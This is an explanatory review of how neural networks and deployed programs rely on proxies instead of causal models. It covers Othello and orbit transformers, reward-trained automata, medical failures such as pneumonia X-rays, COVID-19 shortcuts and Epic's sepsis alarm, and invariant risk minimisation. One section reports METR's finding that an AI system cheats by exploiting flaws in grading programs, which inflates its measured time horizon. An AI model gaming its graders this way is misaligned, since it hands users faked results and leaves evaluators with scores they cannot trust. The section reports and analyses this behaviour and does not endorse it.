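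In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five separate samples of its predictions. The search found Newton's law every time from the simple method's predictions, but it found five different nonsensical formulas from the network's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

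Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no law, so these results don't show that the network contained five laws of gravity. The safer conclusion is that it didn't use Newton's. The larger test was also harder than it looks, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The path therefore doesn't reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too.

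A smaller test used three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, even though the models' training text contained a great deal of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

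For worlds with a limited number of states, such as Othello, Vafa and colleagues defined two measures. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its predictions for other examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. R-IB is high if the network makes the same prediction for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. D-IB is high if it tends to make different predictions for different boards. A network that always predicted 0 would do perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. Vafa and colleagues scaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

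They also fine-tuned networks on three simple facts about the board. The table compares a transformer first trained to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.

| | Random start | Trained on Othello first |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction (R-IB) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different predictions (D-IB) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
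| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Networks in the study with better scores on the two measures tended to do better on the three practical tasks. But learning Othello made the transformer much better at all three tasks without improving its scores, so a low score doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

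Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks learned enough of the board to find legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The transformer's D-IB score was also lower for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for pairs with different legal moves (0.63). This resembles Dalla Riva's result about evolution, in which selection preserves only the distinctions that an animal's tasks require. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, but the network receives the full list of moves played so far every time, so it can work out the legal moves at each turn without keeping a complete board.

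### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit network had not learned Newton's law and what would lead it to do so. They made three changes to how a transformer learns about orbits.

The first was *spatial smoothness*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, so their network began training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. From the codes the network learned for the bins, Liu and colleagues could recover the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circle came out as four blurred clouds. In simpler experiments with waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The poor map may not fully explain the original failure, because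 they used a linear probe on the codes alone, and later layers could hold position in another form, as the Othello network held colours.

Ordinary numbers caused a different problem. As the network built predictions on its own earlier ones, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors. They call this *spatial stability*.

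The resulting network predicted well but still did not represent force accurately. It had learned something closer to Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came decades before Newton explained them. The last change, *temporal locality*, limited the network to the two most recent positions. The table gives the approximate R² of a linear probe for each kind of quantity.

| Positions the network can see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
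|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and gravity determines how that motion changes. If the time between observations is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1. If it is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) 0.2 time units ago, the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for its next position, which is off by about 0.0001. Without the acceleration, the error would be 0.04. A network given only two positions has to calculate something like this, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and extend it.

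Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse, gave better predictions than Newton's. Newton's formula uses two positions and doubles any error in the current one, so if both have independent errors of typical size σ, the error in the forecast is about √5σ, or 2.2σ. Fitting a curve through 100 positions averages out much of the error. Training that rewarded only accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's method, and Liu and colleagues had to withhold information to get the model to learn Newton's.

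Gravity makes planets follow ellipses, so the ellipse isn't a proxy in the way that pasture is for cows. But it describes the path that the force produces rather than the force itself. If an asteroid knocked the planet into a new orbit, most of the 100 positions would belong to the old ellipse and would mislead the curve-fitter. After two new observations, the other network would be using only positions from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents the force to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

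A linear probe can find approximately the right force in a network even if the network does not use it. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so the probe can read the force from any network that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the orbit changed, and did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier network failed.

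They also gave every sun the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the largest sun could be ten times as massive as the smallest, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one. The paper shows that small changes in design can affect what a network represents, but it doesn't show that these changes would have solved the original problem.

### Why probes and behavioural tests disagree

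Probes of Othello networks recover the board almost perfectly, while Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias measures suggest that similar networks don't rely on the board when they learn something new. Both results can be correct, because a network can encode the board without using it to learn a new task.

Nanda and colleagues trained their probe on as many as 3.5 million games, with the correct board for each. That is enough data to find the information if it is anywhere in the network's activity in a suitable form. The inductive-bias test provides only 100 examples and measures which information the network uses first. A network may therefore contain information that a probe can find but that the network doesn't readily use in the inductive-bias test.

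The network may also record more than the board, such as the order of the moves. A probe can ignore the order, and editing the recorded board will change which moves the network treats as legal. But fine-tuning on a few random labels may tie some of the labels to the order of the moves. The network would then give different answers for two games that reached the same board, and its R-IB score would fall even though its record of the board was perfect.

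Random labels make this more likely. A record of separate squares makes it easy to count the black discs, but not to work out a label assigned to a whole board without regard to the labels of neighbouring boards. This may be why learning Othello helped so much with counting discs but not with the two measures. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. The transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB with 10 examples, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500.

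Editing a network's activity is a stronger test than probing it, but it shows only that the network uses the information for the task the researchers checked. The Othello edits changed which moves the network predicted as legal, but the network might still not use its information about the board when learning a new task.

Someone who wants a program to keep predicting legal moves should therefore give more weight to the edits, while a scientist who hopes to fine-tune a network on a few measurements should care more about how it generalises from them.

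### When reward teaches the hidden state

Most of these networks learned by predicting the next item in a sequence. An agent that learns from reward may get much less information about the state of its world. Allchin (2026) studied this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* using *finite automata*, simple machines that move between a few states according to the symbols they receive.

In one task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even. It sees every symbol but chooses only about half of them, while the environment picks the others at random. An agent that remembers whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even can win 75% of the time, because it chooses the last symbol half the time and otherwise has a 50% chance of winning. An agent that chooses at random wins 50% of the time, which is two thirds of the best possible score.

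With a basic training method, the agent's score stayed at that level and a probe found no sign of the count, even after five times as much training. A stronger method raised the average score to about 80% of the best possible, and the probe could then partly recover the count. When Allchin trained the same network design directly on the correct states, it learned them perfectly, which shows that the network was capable of more.

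The reward was a poor training signal because a single random symbol later in the sequence makes odd and even equally likely. Whether the agent wins then gives no information about its earlier choice. Other automata have the same difficulty if no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Allchin calls these *permutation automata*. In them, different states stay different under the same later symbols, so the agent has to track the sequence from the start. If the rule were only that the last symbol must be 0, the agent could ignore everything before it.

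Allchin tested this idea on 153 new automata with three to seven states. An agent counted as failing the probe if the probe's improvement over always guessing the most common state was less than half the maximum possible.

| | Failed the probe | State readable, but low reward | State readable and high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation automata (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other automata (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

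The 106 agents that failed the probe mostly earned little reward. Their median score was 48% of the best possible, and only 2 reached 85%. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, did very well in training while ignoring the coin, probably because the CoinRun levels contained an excellent proxy, the right-hand end of the level, and random automata seldom contain one.

An agent's reward also couldn't show why it did badly. In one task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward, although the probe recovered the state well. In another, based on the check digit in barcodes, the agent also did poorly, but the probe recovered none of it. From the rewards alone, an engineer couldn't tell that the first agent needed to learn better choices while the second needed to learn the state.

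A readable state didn't always guide the agent's choices either. Allchin edited the state in five agents that had learned a similar task. In three, the edits changed the agent's choice as expected more often than random edits did, though the margin varied. In the other two, they had no more effect than random edits.

Agents did better when their observations were more informative. In a task that required tracking a number's remainder after division by five, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the state on one step in ten and was random otherwise. Agents then reached 90% of the best possible reward. When they also learned to predict the symbol, they reached 93%, and the state became easier to read. The networks and tasks are small, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems, but the difference between scarce rewards and informative observations probably does.

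### Games with unfamiliar rules

Researchers tested each of these networks in the world it was trained in. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, instead puts AI systems into small games that are new to them, without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* said that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model. The foundation uses the first score to compare Astra with other models.

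A system that does well under unfamiliar rules must learn something during play about what its actions do. A fixed habit like running to the right would not be enough across many different games. The increase from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is therefore evidence that systems have become much better at learning within a game, so the failures of the smaller networks are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

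High scores are weaker evidence of how completely the system knows a game. Designers tend to reuse ideas, such as walls that block movement and objects that open doors, so a system with experience of many games can guess many rules correctly. It also needs to learn only the rules that matter for winning, much as the Othello networks needed only enough of the board to find legal moves. Researchers could test for more complete knowledge by giving the system a new goal in a game it has already won, asking it to predict the results of moves it had no reason to try, or changing one rule without warning.

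The two scores for Astra also make it harder to tell where any model of the game is stored. The network was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. If that software helps by saving the system's notes on earlier moves, those notes may contain some of its knowledge of the rules. A researcher who edited only the network's internal activity could then see little change in its play, because the system could read the correct rule again on the next turn.

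## What deployed and field-tested systems show

Most of the well-documented failures outside the laboratory are medical, because hospitals keep detailed records. Researchers can use them to compare a program's predictions with what happened to patients, test the program at another hospital, or change its inputs. But hospitals have no rulebook against which researchers could check the program's model of the world.

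Many of these studies report an *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen patient who has the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

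The hospital served as a proxy for pneumonia, which the labels indicated in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. By these figures, in about three quarters of all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. Nearly all the other pairs are ties, which the AUC counts as half correct.

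Identifying the hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help the network on the Indiana X-rays, which all come from one system. It also doesn't help when the network is tested on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone, where its AUC was 0.805, or from the NIH alone, where it was 0.733. The network was therefore about as good at reading X-rays from Indiana as those from the hospitals it had trained on, and the AUC of 0.931 overstated its skill on all three.

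A second network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital. To test whether networks used this information when diagnosing pneumonia, Zech and colleagues made five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in each collection but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

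| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same hospitals. Its results in Indiana seem to have worsened, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. When the original hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals.

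The hospitals also differed in their patients and their labels. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A network that recognised Mount Sinai was therefore detecting real differences in illness as well as differences in record-keeping.

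Training and using a program at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell every time whether an X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

### COVID-19 and the edges of the picture

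Early in the pandemic, researchers published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own networks in the same way. The 408 positive X-rays came mainly from scientific papers and websites, and all the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative X-rays perfectly. When tested on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

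The researchers looked for the causes by finding which parts of an image most affected the network's answer and then changing those parts. One such part was the marker that labels the patient's left or right side. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a healthy patient. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the sick one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in COVID-19-positive images, also raised the estimated odds.

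The networks may also have used some genuine signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make negative images look positive, it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also altered the markers and the edges of the picture.

DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a proxy can still work at a new hospital. In images from either collection, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back. If either feature was linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network could do well in both without detecting the disease. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That may be right, but although they showed that these proxies could carry over, they did not show how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

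Networks trained on the Valencia collection also did much worse on the other one, even though Valencia's positive and negative images came from the same region. The reason may be that the positive images came from more hospitals and a later period than the negative ones. Better curation does seem to remove some proxies, though. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the diagnosis in a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

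A model's performance can drop even on new patients from the same institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reported that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from one institution, which ran almost a year later than the first set. The researchers did not assume that a proxy was responsible, and also examined whether the result depended on which patients were in the training set.

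### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

These X-ray networks were research models, but hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that Epic Systems, a medical-records company, released in 2018. It repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can quickly become fatal.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight patients it flagged had sepsis.

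Both the hospital and the definition of sepsis had changed, so the lower score didn't show that the program relied on a proxy. Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise about when sepsis began. The team accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

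Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a likely proxy by looking at when Epic's program made its predictions. Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria and respond by ordering antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came first. Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's program with a simple model of their own that used data such as vital signs and age but not doctors' orders.

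| Predictions included | AUC, Epic's program | AUC, model without doctors' orders |
|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only those that also came before any of the orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, Epic's program did no better than guessing. It seems to have depended on people who already had a good idea of the answer. But while its AUC fell by 0.15, the simple model's also fell, by 0.09. Much of the fall in Epic's AUC therefore probably came from having less information earlier in a patient's stay, and the doctors' orders may explain only the rest.

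A doctor's suspicion is good evidence of sepsis, so a researcher could reasonably use it to count past cases. But it is no use in an alarm for that doctor, who needs to be alerted to patients nobody suspects yet.

The timing of predictions also affects how to read other studies of the program. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure matches Kamran and colleagues' result for predictions made before any orders. Counting every prediction at the same hospital gave 0.87, so the range may reflect which predictions were counted as well as differences between hospitals.

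Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's range was still about 0.80 to 0.90.

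The new version therefore seems to give doctors information they don't already have. Epic used a different kind of model, addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let each hospital tune the program on its own patients, so it is hard to say which change was responsible. Many alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the program flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital could not simply copy another's settings. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

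### Asthma and intensive care

A program can also be accurate at every hospital and still give dangerous advice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One of the project's programs learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

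The learned rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die matched the records. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low.

Suppose 6% of patients with asthma die under normal care, compared with 11% of other patients, but 25% of those with asthma would die if they were sent home. A prediction of 6% is correct as long as nobody uses it to send them home. To decide who can go home safely, the hospital needs the 25% figure, and records of patients who were nearly all in intensive care contain little information about it. The two figures illustrate the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. Testing the program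 at other hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because doctors there probably treated asthma in the same way.

Whether the program is good therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers a later version suitable for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get.

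The project's most accurate programs were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem in a network, but they could not tell what similar problems the network had, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that shows the effect of each clue as a graph. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but an expert could remove that effect or redraw the graph.

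The graphs also showed suspicious effects for other patients. Those with chest pain or chronic lung disease had lower predicted risks, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. Predicted risks were also lower for patients whose blood hadn't been tested for urea, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. These patients probably looked well, so doctors didn't order the test. Like Epic's program, the model had learned partly from the doctors' judgement.

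Removing the asthma effect makes the program safer, but the risk for patients treated at home is still unknown. Deleting asthma from the records and retraining might not remove the effect, because the program could learn it from wheezing, which is also in the records.

### Predicting the wrong quantity

The program in the asthma case predicted the outcome that doctors cared about, but sometimes the quantity a program is trained to predict is itself a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that its designers used cost as a measure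 of need because cost summarises many kinds of care in one number and is available in many data sets.

Sicker patients tend to cost more, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A program that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing patients with the same score. At a score near the top of the range, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

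A more accurate forecast of cost would not have prevented this failure. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to train the program to predict a measure that combined health with cost. The change reduced the gap in chronic conditions by 84%, which is strong evidence that the choice of target had caused most of the gap.

Sepsis programs may have a similar problem. Many of them learn to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition. By their judgement, a program that always warned 4 hours before the patient met it would still be 3 hours late on average.

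### Proxies that drift and proxies that last

A proxy can also fail because people gradually change their behavior. In 2008, Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from what people searched for. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe how they compared 50 million common searches with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and chose the 45 that together matched best. On held-out data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures and were available a week or two earlier.

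In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) described how Google's system for estimating flu from searches went wrong. Google had many searches to choose from and few data points to match, so some searches fitted only because they also rose in winter. Google's researchers removed those about high-school basketball by hand, but the first version still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring. A revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 its estimates were more than twice the official figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

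People search for flu when they are ill, but also when the news worries them or when Google suggests a search. Lazer and colleagues thought that Google's changes to its search engine were a likely cause of the later errors. If so, the company was changing the proxy while relying on it. Official figures from two weeks earlier predicted flu better than Google's estimates did, but combining the two worked better still, so the searches still contained useful information. A forecaster could have corrected much of the drift by regularly checking the estimates against recent official figures.

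Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) mentions a hospital algorithm whose predictions became much less accurate when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients.

Some proxies last much longer. Since 2003, doctors have used a score called CURB-65 to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Lim and colleagues developed it from the records of about a thousand patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. In 2010, Chalmers and colleagues combined the results of later studies and found that the score's AUC for predicting death was about 0.8.

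High urea is a proxy. It doesn't usually kill pneumonia patients, but it predicts death because it rises when the kidneys are failing or the patient is badly dehydrated. Bodies work in much the same way in Nottingham and Auckland, laboratories measure urea in similar ways, and patients can't easily change it in response to the score. None of this was true of flu searches. But the score shares the problem with asthma. It was developed from patients who were getting hospital care, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a patient would do equally well without that care.

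### Programs trained without labels

The general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to new tasks have often learned from images that nobody labelled for those tasks. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks are less likely to pick up shortcuts.

Researchers looked for the features that made neural networks treat two images as similar. A network trained on medical images and their captions treated chest X-rays as similar partly because of writing on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on that network did well overall, but gave many more false alarms on X-rays from one source than from another. Some networks trained on everyday photographs grouped pictures of fish partly by the people in them.

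Another case was a program for inspecting factory products. It learned what undamaged products looked like and flagged anything too different. Kauffmann and colleagues found that it relied partly on fine-grained noise in the images. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which removed some of that noise, the program missed many more defects. An engineer would ordinarily see such a change as an improvement and might not retest the program.

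These shortcuts can spread because many classifiers may use the same general-purpose network. A hospital could collect its own labelled X-rays carefully, and its classifier could still inherit the network's tendency to respond to writing. But the tests covered only a handful of networks and used changes that the researchers considered plausible.

### When cheating changes the score

It has become hard even to decide what counts as success for the most capable general-purpose systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

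A system cheats in this sense if it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that grades its work. In controlled studies of reward hacking, researchers can calculate both the true score and the score that the system exploits, but METR had to judge which successful attempts were genuine.

The estimates differ so much partly because a time horizon is the task length at which a system's success rate crosses 50%. If the success rate fell by 5 percentage points each time task length doubled, and counting cheating as success raised it by 23 points at every length, the time horizon would increase by 4.6 doublings, or about 24 times. That is roughly the ratio between METR's two figures, although cheating may not have been equally common at every length. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few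 long tasks, so the higher figure is a poor measure of ability.

Someone who wants working software should use the lower figure, since faked results don't help them. But that figure may underestimate what the system can do, because a system that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. To find out, METR would have to close the loophole and give the system the same task again.

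### Failures that get published

These cases don't show how often deployed systems rely on fragile proxies, because researchers have more reason to investigate and publish failures than successes. Suppose hospitals move 100 programs to new sites and 20 get much worse. If researchers publish half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, the journals will contain 10 failures and 8 successes. A reader could conclude that most of the programs got much worse, when only a fifth did. Some failures also go unnoticed because many hospitals never check their programs locally, which biases the published record in the opposite direction.

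Comparisons between hospitals are also hard to interpret because several things usually differ at once. In Zech and colleagues' study, the patients, scanners and labels all differed. A fall in accuracy might come from the model's reliance on a proxy, from sicker patients or from a different definition of the disease. Swapping the markers on the X-rays gave stronger evidence of a proxy because it changed nothing else in the images.

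Researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison in a working hospital. In their 2026 study of Epic's sepsis programs, Wong and colleagues had the old version calculate scores silently while the new one raised the alerts, so both were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The comparison could still have favored the new version, because the definition required doctors to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt them to do both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers therefore checked whether recorded sepsis had become more common after the new alerts began, and found that it had not.

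## Training methods meant to replace proxies with causes

Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma effect from their pneumonia model because an expert could see it on a graph. Few networks are that easy to read, and nobody knows in advance which proxies a network will find, so researchers have also tried to change how networks learn. Their methods differ mainly in the extra information they give the network. An engineer can tell it which examples came from the same place, show it more cases where the proxy fails, or let it act and observe the results.

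### Invariant risk minimisation

Engineers usually shuffle all their training examples together. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that this destroys useful information. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% do in another, the difference suggests that pasture isn't what makes an animal a cow. They therefore keep the examples in separate sets, called *environments*, and look for patterns that hold equally well in all of them.

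Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), treats a network as two parts. A *representation* Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into an answer. If *Rᵉ* is the average loss in environment *e*, IRM chooses Φ and *w* to

minimise Σₑ *Rᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ),

on the condition that *w* is the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately.

They tested the method on Coloured MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

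The condition rules out colour because no single weight for it is best in both environments. In log-odds, the best weight for colour is ln 4 (1.39) in the first environment and ln 9 (2.20) in the second, while the best weight for shape is ln 3 (1.10) in both.

Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version turns it into a penalty. Φ now produces the whole prediction, *w* is a number fixed at 1 that multiplies it, and training minimises

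Σₑ [*Rᵉ*(Φ) + λ × (slope of *Rᵉ*(*w* · Φ) at *w* = 1)²].

The slope is zero if making every prediction slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. Suppose one rule follows colour and is always 85% confident, while another follows shape and is always 75% confident. Their total losses are 0.85 and 1.12, so ordinary training would select the colour rule. That rule is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, and its squared slopes add up to 0.015, while the shape rule has no penalty. The shape rule therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty only if λ, which someone has to choose, is above about 19.

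| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy when colour reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without using colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM training removed most of the network's reliance on colour, although the researchers had not specified that colour was the proxy. But this was an easy case, because colour was the only thing that differed between the environments.

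### When a proxy looks invariant

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM can fail if there are several proxies and few environments. For example, a program might score each photograph for greenness and fencing. In one environment, cow pictures average 2 for greenness and 1 for fencing, while other pictures average −2 and −1. In a second environment, cow pictures average 1 for greenness and 2 for fencing, while other pictures average −1 and −2. Each score has independent noise with variance 1.

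Neither score has the same relation to cows in both environments, but their sum does, since it averages 3 for cows and −3 for other animals in both. The best weight on the sum is the same in both environments, so IRM's condition allows a rule based on the sum. That rule would be right 98% of the time in training, but about 2% of the time in a new environment where both relations reversed.

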